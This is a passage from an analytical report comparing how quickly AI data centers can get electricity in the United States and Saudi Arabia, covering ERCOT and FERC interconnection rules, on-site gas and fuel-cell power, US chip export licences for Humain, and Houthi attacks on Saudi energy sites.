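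ERCOT aims to deliver its audit report on 10 December, a week before the commission meets. It has conceded that it will miss the 9 April 2027 date for the Batch Zero results, and as of August it had no new date. An analyst at the bank Jefferies warned that the state's legislative session could cause further delay. Environmental permits have begun to move again, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026).

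Meanwhile the state was finishing its rules under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law. The law requires the commission to set connection standards for consumers of 75 MW or more, and it allows ERCOT to cut power to newly connected ones in an emergency. The commission adopted the standards in September 2026, after softening its March proposal. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to meet the milestones that lead up to switching on. These changes help serious developers whose equipment arrives late, but they also make it cheaper for speculative ones to stay in the queue.

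Bruch's own standard was a stable framework that investors can plan around, and Texas failed it badly in 2026. But the episode is also awkward for his argument, because one official stopped hundreds of projects in a day, and the Saudi state has far more control over electricity. It could use that control to stop every project as well as to speed them up.

### Federal rules: thirteen months of proposals

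In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, used the Energy Department's unusual power to propose rules to FERC, asking it to consider reforming how large consumers connect to the interstate grid. FERC responded in June 2026 with separate orders requiring each regional grid operator to justify its existing rules or change them. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, judged that the orders fell short of what the administration wanted but kept the operators on a "short leash". FERC's David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*.

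Separate orders have a practical advantage over a single national rule, which would have required every operator to adopt the same text. Rules of that kind have led to years of filings and lawsuits. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), a law firm's analysis, compares the June orders to earlier case-by-case proceedings that produced workable terms with less litigation. But a developer comparing sites in five regions will still have to learn five sets of rules.

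The law firm Van Ness Feldman describes the June orders as one of FERC's most explicit claims to jurisdiction over transmission service for large consumers. Yet on 9 October FERC rejected most of a PJM plan, saying it intruded on the states' authority. PJM had wanted to require large consumers to bring new generating capacity or accept cuts when power was short. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC also thought the plan might be discriminatory. FERC had separately denied a complaint by PJM's market monitor that sought to establish PJM's authority to reject large consumers, according to RTO Insider. PJM therefore can't easily turn data centers away, and its attempt to set conditions for them has largely failed.

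On 16 November PJM tried again with a proposal called Fast Energization. PJM would study power plants and large consumers together, cutting the time from two years to one. It would also require proof of readiness earlier, to remove speculative projects, and offer new kinds of service to customers who can limit their use of the grid. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. Four other grid operators also filed reforms that month (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*).

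PJM's plan to study power plants and large consumers together may not speed up connections. Writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the plan would create a "mega queue" and slow down both new plants and new customers. The association's members want cheap, quick connections, so he is not a neutral judge. But PJM (2025) had itself warned FERC a year earlier that a central process for large consumers would bring costs, complaints of delay and other complications likely to frustrate the aim of speed. A single study could remove duplicate work, as PJM now hopes, but it could also make a data center that is ready to build wait for hundreds of projects that are not ready.

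Even if the plan works, it saves a year at most. PJM acknowledges that it can influence only the study, and a transmission line takes just as long to build afterwards.

### Who pays, and who objects

A utility that builds a substation for a data center recovers the cost from its customers over decades. If the data center never opens, or closes after five years, households and other businesses may pay the rest. Regulators therefore want commitments before construction starts, and negotiating them takes time. FERC's June orders require large customers to sign agreements guaranteeing a minimum payment toward the cost of the transmission network, and to back the guarantee with security, according to the law firm White & Case. In an October filing, the Energy Department pressed PJM to track whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled, so that the costs of new generation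 can go to the customers who caused them. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, calls the filing rare.

These disputes slow down connections, but guarantees also drive out applicants who don't intend to build, which shortens the wait for the others.

Local opposition is a more serious problem for developers. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure to restrict their construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. Opponents object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

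The country has thousands of counties and towns, so a developer who loses a vote in one can look elsewhere, but must then start the grid connection process again. In the made-up example, the request, study and agreement took 16 months, and a developer who changes sites after signing loses all of that time. The votes matter even more because they suggest that local opposition could grow over the next few years. The most useful ways around the grid put gas turbines beside the data center, which gives neighbors another reason to object.

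### Gas turbines and engines at the site

On Columbia Energy Exchange, Bruch spoke of American efforts to generate electricity "in the shortest possible timeframe", and Bordoff gave the example of companies that turn old aircraft engines into power plants. A jet engine is a gas turbine, so it can be adapted to burn natural gas and turn a generator. The result is a compact power plant that a truck can deliver.

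Piston engines are the other common choice. They resemble very large truck engines that run on gas, and each supplies roughly 10 to 20 MW. Because each engine is small, a site needs less spare capacity. A 100 MW data center that runs on two 50 MW turbines needs a third in reserve, or 150 MW in all. If it ran on 10 MW engines instead, it might need ten plus two spares, or only 120 MW.

The time saved depends on when the equipment arrives and the permit is issued. The site that needs a new line would wait 58 months for the grid. If turbines arrive after 24 months, crews take six more to install and test them, and the air permit and gas pipeline are ready by then, the site would have power after 30 months, 28 months early. If the turbines take 54 months to arrive, it would have power after 60 months, two months later than from the grid. Turbines therefore save time only for developers who can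 get them soon enough, and manufacturers have long order books.

Air permits can reduce the time saved. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and a large plant needs a permit before construction. Federal law gives the permitting authority up to a year to decide once an application is complete. Modeling the pollution beforehand takes additional months, and lawsuits can add more. Developers can often do this work while they wait for turbines, in which case the permit adds no delay.

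Fuel is a harder limit for some sites. A simple-cycle turbine converts perhaps 38 percent of the energy in its gas to electricity, so a 100 MW data center needs about 260 MW of gas. A combined-cycle plant, at around 60 percent, would need about 165 MW. The turbines that are quickest to install therefore need the biggest pipeline, and a site far from one waits for gas instead of a power line. Fuel and spare machines also make on-site power expensive.

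The legal advantage is greatest when a site has no grid connection. According to ERCOT's announcement of Batch Zero (2026), such a site in Texas generally falls outside ERCOT's process, so it doesn't have to wait for the batch study, although it may have to register with the state commission. It may still need environmental permits, and the August order also delayed their review.

### Fuel cells and batteries

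A fuel cell produces electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Factories make fuel cells as modules of a few hundred kilowatts, which a developer can install in rows, adding more as the data center grows. They need no turbine, and they emit very little nitrogen oxide, which makes an air permit easier to get. If the modules for the same made-up site arrived after 12 months and took six months to install, the site would have power after 18 months, a year sooner than if it had waited two years for turbines.

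Fuel cells still need a gas supply and emit carbon dioxide. They cost more to buy than turbines with the same output, and they lose performance and need replacing after some years of constant use. They also respond slowly to sudden changes in demand, so an AI data center usually has to pair them with batteries or a similar device.

Batteries can make other power sources usable for data centers, but they generate no power themselves and cannot run a data center for long. At a site without a grid connection, a battery absorbs the quick swings in demand that AI computing causes. If a turbine stops, the battery carries the load until a spare one starts. At a site with a weak grid connection, a battery supplies the data center for a few hours when the grid has no spare capacity, then recharges overnight. Replacing 50 MW for four hours takes a battery that stores 200 MWh. Such a battery can cover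 a hot evening, but the site would also need generators for a three-day cold spell.

### Sites beside power plants

A power plant already has a substation and high-capacity power lines. A data center next door can draw electricity directly from the plant and may need only a short cable, so it can in principle skip the slowest parts of construction.

An existing plant already serves other customers. If a 1 GW plant sells all its output to the data center beside it, the public grid has to find 1 GW elsewhere. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for such sites. The order also limits the time they save, because an existing plant may not withdraw its capacity from the grid until every upgrade needed for reliability is in service, and its owner pays for the upgrades, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. If the grid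 needs a new line to replace the plant's power, the data center has to wait for that line. FERC also told PJM to revise its rules on how much of its own generation a site may subtract from its demand, according to National Law Review. Those rules determine how much a site with its own plant pays toward the grid it relies on as backup.

New plants avoid this problem because nobody depends on them yet. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and part of the South, has planned a fast track for plants that supply a large consumer beside them and send no power onto the wider network (Climate Solutions Law, 2026). The grid study can be short because engineers don't have to find lines to carry the electricity away, but the plant takes as long to build as any other.

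### Earlier connection in return for flexibility

Engineers build the grid for its busiest hours, so parts of it stand idle for most of the year. When Bordoff raised this in the podcast, Bruch agreed that using existing lines better would be essential, because nobody could build new ones in time. A flexible connection uses this spare capacity by letting a data center connect before the grid upgrade is finished, if it agrees to draw less power whenever the network is full.

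Suppose a local line can carry 500 MW. Other customers use 350 MW most of the time but 450 MW during the 200 busiest hours of the year. A data center that needs a constant 100 MW would overload the line by 50 MW in those 200 hours, so an ordinary study would require a new line. If the data center agrees to use 50 MW less during those hours, it loses 10,000 megawatt-hours a year, about 1.1 percent of what it would otherwise use. In the earlier example, a site that does not have to wait for a new line gets power after 42 months instead of 58.

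This is the strongest part of the American case because it needs very little new equipment. It can also be combined with the other methods. A site with engines or batteries can draw less from the grid while its computers keep running, and it keeps the engines as backup once the new line is finished. In *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, an engineer's view of the June orders, Savalia (2026) expects that customers who arrive ready to be flexible will get power faster.

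Some regions already have rules for this. In January 2026 FERC approved a special process for large consumers at SPP, the grid operator for much of the central United States, as FERC's *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) records. FERC has also approved an SPP service that doesn't guarantee power at every hour. ERCOT's new Batch Zero framework includes two such routes, though both are subject to the framework's delays. One lets a customer subtract its on-site generation from the grid capacity it requests, so a 500 MW data center with 400 MW of dependable generation might request only 100 MW. The other lets ERCOT's control system automatically cut the customer's demand when nearby lines are full. PJM's new proposal includes an interim service while grid upgrades are under construction, but FERC rejected an earlier version in October and may not decide on this one until March.

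Flexibility also has physical limits. A local line may be full for only a few hours a year, while a region short of power plants may need cuts on many hot days in a row. The data center then depends on its own generators, and permits often limit how many hours diesel generators can run. The owner must also believe that the cuts will stay as rare as the grid study predicted.

Data centers can also endanger the grid by disconnecting suddenly. On 22 July 2026, a routine disturbance on the PJM network caused data centers with a demand of nearly 3.9 GW to switch to their own generators at once. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026), it was the largest such event in PJM's history, and it affected voltage and frequency across the entire eastern grid. When that much demand disappears at once, power plants are producing too much and must reduce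 their output. PJM kept control and has since proposed rules that would require data centers to stay connected through small disturbances. Any rule that rewards flexibility has to distinguish planned, gradual cuts in demand, which help the grid, from unplanned cuts of the same size, which can damage it.

### How much on-site power there is

Any national total for on-site power, planned or running, is at best an estimate, because PJM has no queue for large consumers and the Texas sites with no grid connection, which matter most here, generally stay out of ERCOT's process. The July event does give a minimum for backup generators already in place, since data centers in a single region have enough of them to carry nearly 3.9 GW. Owners buy these generators for emergencies, so the figure doesn't show how much on-site capacity supplies data centers every day.

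Figures for planned plants need even more caution. A developer can announce a gas plant without having turbines, a permit or a pipeline. Spare turbines also inflate the total, since a site with 150 MW of capacity may serve only 100 MW of demand. Some developers plan to use on-site power only until they can connect to the grid, so the same data center can appear in both the figures for planned gas plants and a utility's connection forecast.

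## The case that chips and war matter more than electricity

Besides electricity, a data center needs advanced chips and a building and power lines that are safe from attack. Saudi Arabia faces obstacles to both that Texas does not. Most advanced chips come from American companies, and the U.S. government decides which ones the kingdom may buy. The Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement that controls much of northern Yemen, have been attacking Saudi energy sites since at least September 2026. These obstacles could lead developers to build elsewhere even if Bruch is right about electricity.

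The date on which computing starts depends on two things besides time to power:

start of computing = longest of (time to power, data center building, chips)

Suppose a Saudi site gets power in month 30 and an American site in month 42, and each building is ready when its power arrives. If the American site also has its chips by then, it starts in month 42. If a licence delays the Saudi chips until month 48, the Saudi site starts six months after the American one, and its owner has paid for 18 months of a grid connection it didn't use. The Saudi site starts first only if its chips arrive before month 42.

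### Why the chips need an American licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep them from Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Buyers in a third country can resell chips or rent out computing time over the internet, so BIS also controls sales to many friendly countries. The controls cover chips made abroad with American technology, so Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, needs a licence even though its chips are made in Taiwan.

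BIS places Saudi Arabia in country group D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and exporters need a licence to send the most advanced AI chips there. The exporter's application states who will receive the chips, how many and for what purpose, and other departments, including Defense and State, can review it.

The legal basis was unclear for almost two years. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but didn't formally repeal it. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It repeals most of the Diffusion Rule and restores the earlier licence requirement for three country groups, including D:4, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

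The new rule also limits which customers a data center may serve. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals a few hundred of Nvidia's newest chips, and BIS adds up the chips in linked data centers, so an operator can't stay below it by splitting a customer's computing across several sites. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export limits through data centers in third countries. Humain can still serve Saudi, European and American customers, but it has to know who they are and who owns them.

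### What Humain may buy and what it has received

The most important approval came on 19 November 2025, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then among Nvidia's most powerful chips. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security was to monitor them continuously.

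The statement doesn't specify those requirements. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged Washington to publish them and set out a clear roadmap for AI exports to the Gulf. A roadmap would help developers more than a single large approval, because a data center takes years to plan and its owner needs to know whether more shipments will follow the first.

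Humain's plans are much larger than the approval:

| Chips for Humain | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year plan of November 2025 | up to 600,000 Nvidia chips or related systems, in Saudi Arabia and the United States | announced |
| Commerce Department approval of November 2025 | equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | approved, with conditions |
| Nvidia expansion, first phase | about 6,000 chips, 14 MW | planned from the fourth quarter of 2026 |
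| Nvidia expansion, second phase | about 21,000 chips, 70 MW | planned for mid-2027, subject to final agreements |
| AMD MI355X systems | a first installation | running by the end of August 2026 |

The last row is the clearest evidence that chips have arrived. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports the companies' announcement that systems with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, were live in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers. Those chips are powerful enough to need a licence, so the licensing process has led to deliveries as well as permissions. It is not publicly clear how many chips Humain has received in total.

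Nvidia announced in May 2025 that Humain would start with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300s, and the export approval came six months later. Bruch said a six-month difference in when a data center starts up could matter greatly. A developer in Texas doesn't need an export licence. The licence doesn't necessarily explain Humain's whole wait, though, since the company also had to find sites, money and customers.

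### Do licences still hold Humain back?

In October 2026, Humain announced that it would add up to 84 MW of computing capacity with Nvidia, or about 27,000 chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of it is for an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown. The first phase uses Blackwell chips, the generation that the 2025 approval covers. The second uses Vera Rubin, the next generation, with the American customer's share due in June 2027 and 20 MW for Humain's own cloud service due in July or August.

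The first phase would use 6,000 chips, about a sixth of the 35,000 approved, so it could go ahead even if Washington approved nothing more.

The second phase is a better test. If the 18,000-chip supercomputer is a separate project, the two projects together need 45,000 chips, 10,000 more than the approval allows. The true excess would be larger, because the limit is measured in GB300 equivalents and each Vera Rubin chip is more powerful than a GB300. If officials counted each Vera Rubin chip as two GB300s, the 21,000 in the second phase would count as 42,000 and exceed the limit on their own. Humain has not made clear whether the 84 MW is part of its earlier plans, but with Vera Rubin chips it probably needs further approval either way.

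The American customer may make that approval easier to get, because officials worry less about diversion when they know the company that will use the chips. But the customer's nationality does not seem to remove the requirement. The November rule exempts American-headquartered buyers in five newly covered countries, such as Malaysia and Brazil, while Morrison Foerster mentions no such exemption for Saudi Arabia.

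American law keeps most licence applications confidential, so the Commerce Department may have approved further chips without announcing them, and Humain and Nvidia may know more than they have said. EconoTimes lists final agreements and deployment plans as the conditions for the second phase and does not mention licences. The companies could have left licences out because they already have them, expect to get them, or did not want to raise doubts in a press release. The expansion is therefore weak evidence that licences have stopped mattering. Delivery of the Vera Rubin chips next summer would be much stronger evidence.

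The 2025 approval covers less than a tenth of the chips Saudi Arabia would need to meet its government's 2030 target for data centers. The first phase works out at about 2.3 kilowatts per chip and the second at 3.3. At the lower rate, 35,000 GB300s would need roughly 80 MW. The 2030 target implies about 2.5 GW of new data centers, which would take between 450,000 and 1.1 million chips to fill, depending on the chips and on how much of the power goes to cooling. Even the 500 MW data center that Humain and Elon Musk's company xAI announced in November 2025 would need at least 150,000 chips.

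For now, chips constrain Humain more than electricity does. The Saudi grid is large enough to supply 14 MW, or even 84 MW, without a new power plant. Humain's borrowing also suggests that chips are the tighter limit. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a post on Nexithon Technologies' company blog, reports that Humain's November loans cover chips for about 25 MW but grid connections for up to 1 GW. However, some of the chip shortage may come from a lack of money or customers, which a more generous licence would not fix.

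### The advantage of Abu Dhabi

A data center company put off by Saudi licences could build in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) instead of returning to Texas. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department let the UAE government and approved companies there buy AI chips without a licence, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The approved companies include G42 and American companies that operate in the country, among them Amazon, Apple and xAI. An American customer who wanted 50 MW in the Gulf next June could avoid the licensing process by choosing Abu Dhabi, where G42 and its partners are building a 1 GW computing cluster on a planned 5 GW campus.

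Freifeld reports that the department justified the change by citing the UAE's long cooperation against Iran and its allies, its part in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. Access to chips therefore depends partly on foreign policy, which Saudi power planners can't influence. Saudi Arabia could still receive the same treatment. The Commerce Department promised in 2025 to keep supporting exports to both countries, and the Middle East Institute's memo argues that the United States needs computing capacity in the Gulf to stay ahead of China.

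Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, describes an opposing push in Congress to add several chip-control bills to the annual defense policy bill after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over reports about his personal conduct, including an alleged relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Huang had personally promoted Nvidia's Gulf deals. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that those deals rest on agreements between governments and would survive, but with less momentum. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honor its contracts but pay more attention to compliance and announce fewer new deals.

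Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, five days after Hancock's article, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), so the loss of momentum may prove small. Concern about smuggling remains. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang testified that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, as PBS News reports in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The executive branch decides on export licences, so Congress has little direct say over any one shipment to Riyadh, but it could still make officials more cautious.

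### Amazon's data centers in Bahrain and the UAE

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck Amazon Web Services' cloud data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. They were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). On 15 September, Amazon announced that it couldn't restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to AFP's *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). It had concluded that it couldn't restore access to data that customers kept only in the affected region.

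Cloud companies normally run several data centers in each region, far enough apart that a fire or power failure in one leaves the others working. This protects customers against accidents, which rarely hit two sites at once, but an attacker can target them all. Amazon has three sites in Bahrain, and the country is so small that they can't be far apart.

Saudi Arabia is much larger, and Humain could put its sites a thousand kilometers apart. But most of the country's current data center capacity is in or around Riyadh and Dammam.

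### The attacks on Saudi Arabia

Saudi authorities have confirmed some of the Houthi attacks, but the only evidence for others is the Houthis' own claims. Saudi officials prefer not to publicize damage, so any damage they admit almost certainly happened. The Houthis, however, gain from exaggerating what they hit.

On 8 September, Saudi authorities confirmed that attacks had halted operations at some energy facilities, started fires and wounded 73 people, according to CNA's *Houthi attacks disrupt Saudi energy facilities, wound 73, authorities say* (2026). The first known damage to the power grid came a few weeks later. MEED's *Drone strike disables Medina power transformer* (2026) reported on 2 October that a drone had hit the Taibah distribution station and disabled one transformer. The station is part of the grid and is separate from the similarly named Taiba gas plants.

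The attacks then reached Dammam, where Bruch had given his interview. On 22 October, ten days after the interview appeared, Arab News reported deadly strikes whose targets included the city's airport and energy infrastructure (Hussain (2026), in *Houthis target civilians as Dammam airport and energy infrastructure attacked*). Dammam is on the Gulf coast, across the country from Yemen, so distance from the border gives a data center little protection.

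On 28 November the Houthis claimed attacks on Riyadh's airport, energy sites and the Jazan oil refinery, which can process 400,000 barrels a day (Irish Times, *Houthis claim attacks on Riyadh airport and energy sites in Saudi Arabia*, 2026). A few days later a drone started a fire at a Saudi gas plant, according to Pavithran's *Houthi drone targets Saudi gas plant as coalition strikes Yemen* (2026).

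The most recent strikes came on Sunday, 6 December. The Saudi-led military coalition in Yemen said it had shot down six drones, three of them headed for the Riyadh region, and later confirmed that a projectile had hit an office tower in the capital. Witnesses identified it as the Al Faisaliah Tower, which the Houthis had named as a target the day before, according to IANS's *Saudi-led coalition says Houthis attack power plant on Farasan Island* (2026).

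That night the coalition also said the Houthis had attacked a power plant on Farasan, an island in the Red Sea near Yemen. Deeb (2026), in *Houthi militia attacks power plant in southwestern Saudi Arabia, coalition says*, dates the statement to Sunday, while Xinhua's *Saudi-led coalition says Houthis attack power plant on Farasan Island* (2026) dates it to Monday. Nobody was hurt. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), the coalition said the weapon was a ballistic missile and did no serious damage.

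The confirmed damage is small relative to the whole electricity supply. It amounts to one transformer in Medina and at most light damage to an island plant, while the country connected 131 transformers in the first half of the year. None of these confirmed strikes hit a data center. The attacks on gas facilities could matter more in the long run because the country is moving its power stations from oil to gas. If gas ran short, older stations that can still burn oil would have to fill in, which is a good reason not to close them too quickly.

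The season has also helped, because the country can cope with losing a power plant more easily outside summer. It has not yet faced such an attack on its power plants on an August afternoon, when demand is near its peak.

### What a strike does to time to power

A drone strike can put a transformer offline for days or destroy it. If shrapnel has punctured a radiator or broken an insulated terminal, a crew with spare parts can often fix it in weeks. Large transformers also contain tens of thousands of liters of flammable oil, which cools and insulates the windings. If the windings burn, the owner has to send the transformer back to a factory or replace it, and replacement takes years unless the utility has a compatible spare.

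Repairs can delay new customers even when their own sites are untouched. In the made-up example of a site beside a strong substation, the transformer arrived in month 40 and the site had power in month 42. Suppose a drone strike in month 38 destroys a similar transformer that supplies part of a city. The utility will probably send the data center's transformer to the city when it arrives, and order another for the data center. If the replacement is ordered in month 38 and takes 24 months, it arrives in month 62 and the data center has power in month 64, 22 months later than it would have without the strike.

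A state-owned grid company can reduce this risk by keeping more spare transformers, but each spare takes a production slot that could have gone to a transformer for a new site. The extra transformer usually installed at a data center gives limited protection because it normally stands beside the others, where a single attack can damage them all.

Shipping is a smaller problem. Turbines and large transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes and travel by sea. Ships bound for Dammam, on the Gulf, have to sail past Iran through the Strait of Hormuz. They can instead unload at a Red Sea port such as Jeddah, but the equipment then has to travel slowly by road for about a thousand kilometers to Riyadh. Ships from Europe can reach Jeddah through the Suez Canal, avoiding both Hormuz and Yemen. Ships from East Asia normally pass Yemen, and avoiding it adds weeks because they have to sail around Africa and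 enter the Red Sea through Suez.

A few weeks matter little in an order that takes two years, and they don't matter at all if something else finishes last.

### Insurance, concrete and second sites

Insurance could be much more expensive than longer voyages. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so an owner has to buy separate cover, and banks may refuse to release a loan without it. The sums are large because the chips cost more than the building. Suppose a 100 MW data center and its chips are worth $4 billion, and war cover costs 1 percent of that value a year. The $40 million premium would nearly equal the center's annual power bill, which is about $44 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. Both prices are only illustrative, but a modest war premium can cancel the savings from the "very competitive" power cost that Bruch praised.

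Owners can also protect the site with concrete walls and steel nets around transformers. These stop fragments and small drones and cost little compared with the equipment behind them, but they do less against a ballistic missile. Cooling equipment is harder to protect because it must release heat into the open air, and a center in Riyadh needs a lot of cooling equipment. Walls add no time if builders put them up while waiting for the transformers to arrive. Designing the center with equipment underground could add many months.

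The surest protection is a second site, which needs its own grid connection. To guarantee 100 MW of computing after the loss of any one site, an owner can build two sites of 100 MW, which need 200 MW of connections, or three of 50 MW, which need 150 MW. A country with 3 GW of connections to offer could then guarantee only 1.5 to 2 GW of computing. Not every customer needs a second site. A company that trains an AI model can save its progress every few hours, keep a copy abroad and resume elsewhere. A bank whose records are all in one place can't risk losing that site, as Amazon's customers in Bahrain learned.

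The risk of attack could cancel a Saudi lead. Suppose a Saudi site gets power 12 months before an American one, and a successful strike would shut the Saudi site for 24 months. With a 5 percent chance of such a strike each year, the owner should expect to lose about six months of operation over five years, which still leaves the Saudi site ahead. At 10 percent, the expected loss is about 12 months, which erases the lead. Nobody can estimate the true chance well, but the Amazon sites show that it isn't negligible in the Gulf. An owner who cannot accept losing the site at all will demand a bigger lead than these averages suggest.

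### Why the plans may survive

People with business in the region say the war has changed little. Bruch said Siemens Energy had rerouted shipments away from the Strait of Hormuz without serious disruption, and the company's regional director said in November that no project had been delayed. In mid-October, Nvidia's Ruth Berry said the company's AI plans in the Middle East "have not changed" despite the conflict (Combs (2026), in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

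All three work for companies that sell to the Gulf and would not want to alarm customers there. Still, Siemens Energy knows where its own shipments are, and a false statement about delays would be exposed once the plants missed their dates. Its account is also plausible because a detour adds little time to a long order. But the account covers only the company's own equipment and schedules, so it would not reflect insurance costs or a customer's quiet decision to build in another country.

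Some outside analysts are confident too. In July the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad (2026) summarized an article in the American magazine Foreign Policy, which argued that Iran was deliberately targeting technology and AI centers in the Gulf but could not defeat the region's ambitions. The article pointed to Ukraine's success in countering Russian strikes. Ukraine has kept its grid running through years of attacks with spare parts from abroad, quick repairs and shelters around transformers. But it has also cut power to homes and factories for hours at a time, and data center operators that promise constant service can't accept such outages. The article also appeared before Amazon gave up on its sites and the Houthis attacked in the autumn.

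The unnamed American customer is better evidence. News of its 50 MW plan came out on 22 October, the day of the Dammam attack and more than six weeks after Saudi energy sites first shut down. At least one American company was then still willing to plan a data center in the kingdom, despite the war and a licence-free alternative next door in the UAE. It had not yet signed a final agreement, however, and the chips are due in June 2027.

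## How long projects have taken in each country

Developers rarely publish the date on which they asked for electricity, so outsiders can't measure time to power directly for most data centers. The closest substitute is the time from the site's announcement or the start of ground work, whichever comes first, until the first computers there have power. This measure is too short if the developer applied to the utility long before telling the public, and too long if the electricity arrived before the chips. It also covers only the first few megawatts, and a large campus may need several more years to reach full size.

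The table applies this clock to both countries. The months in parentheses count from the start date.

| Site | Megawatts | Source of power | Start | First power to computers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Saudi Arabia** | | | | | |
| Humain, Riyadh and Dammam | up to 100 each | grid, as far as is known | by August 2025 | due in the second quarter of 2026, not confirmed | some Humain computers running, location unclear |
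| Oxagon, first stage | 100 | renewable energy (planned) | February 2025 | due in late 2027 or 2028 (32 months or more) | under construction |
| xAI and Humain | 500 | not announced | November 2025 | no date | framework agreement |
| Al-Saad, first building | 100, with an option for 200 | grid, through new substations | by May 2026 | no date | out to tender |
| Together AI and Humain | 250 | not announced | about September 2026 | no date | announced |
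| **United States** | | | | | |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | about 150 | gas turbines, then grid | about May 2024 | by September 2024 (4) | running |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | about 350 in January 2026 | mainly gas turbines | March 2025 | by January 2026 (10 or less) | running |
| Abilene, Texas | about 200 in the first phase, 1,200 planned | grid and gas turbines | June 2024 | by July 2025 (13) | running |
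| New Carlisle, Indiana | about 2,200 planned | grid | April 2024 | by October 2025 (18 or less) | running |
| Digital Realty, Santa Clara, California | 48 | grid | 2019 | none by November 2025 (over 70) | built, waiting for the grid |
| Project Matador, Texas | 17,000 proposed | mostly on-site | June 2025 | none | stalled in April 2026 |

The fastest American sites have been much faster than anything Saudi Arabia has confirmed. But the slowest site in the table is also American, and most of the Saudi projects started too recently to have finished.

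### Humain's first sites in Riyadh and Dammam

Humain launched in May 2025 and broke ground on its first two data centers within about three months. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, expected both to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025).

By the end of August 2026, Humain's first AMD systems were serving customers. Its cloud service soon ran on Nvidia chips too. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* reports a plan to expand that service to roughly 35 MW by mid-2027. It is not publicly clear whether these computers are in the two new sites or in older buildings. If they are in the new sites, first power came about a year after ground work, as quickly as at Abilene.

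Even then, the sites have probably opened with far less than 100 MW each. The 35 MW planned for mid-2027 is less than a fifth of the 200 MW that Amin expected a year earlier, although Humain may run other computers besides its Nvidia cloud. National figures also suggest that the sites opened with less. Another 200 MW would have raised Saudi capacity by more than 40 percent, and the communications ministry (MCIT) likes to publicize such growth. Yet on 18 August, MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026) still cited the first-quarter total.

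The shortfall may have little to do with electricity. The US government approved Humain's first large chip purchase in November 2025, only five to seven months before the planned opening.

Construction itself seems quick, at least as planned. The Saudi company Al Moammar Information Systems has a 12-month contract to design and build another data center for Humain, worth an estimated $501 million according to Zawya's *Saudi’s MIS to build AI-focused data centre for HUMAIN*. Oxagon and Al-Saad are each expected to cost about $1 billion for 100 MW, so this contract would pay for around 50 MW at the same price. The 12 months is a target, and the substation and power line may follow a different schedule.

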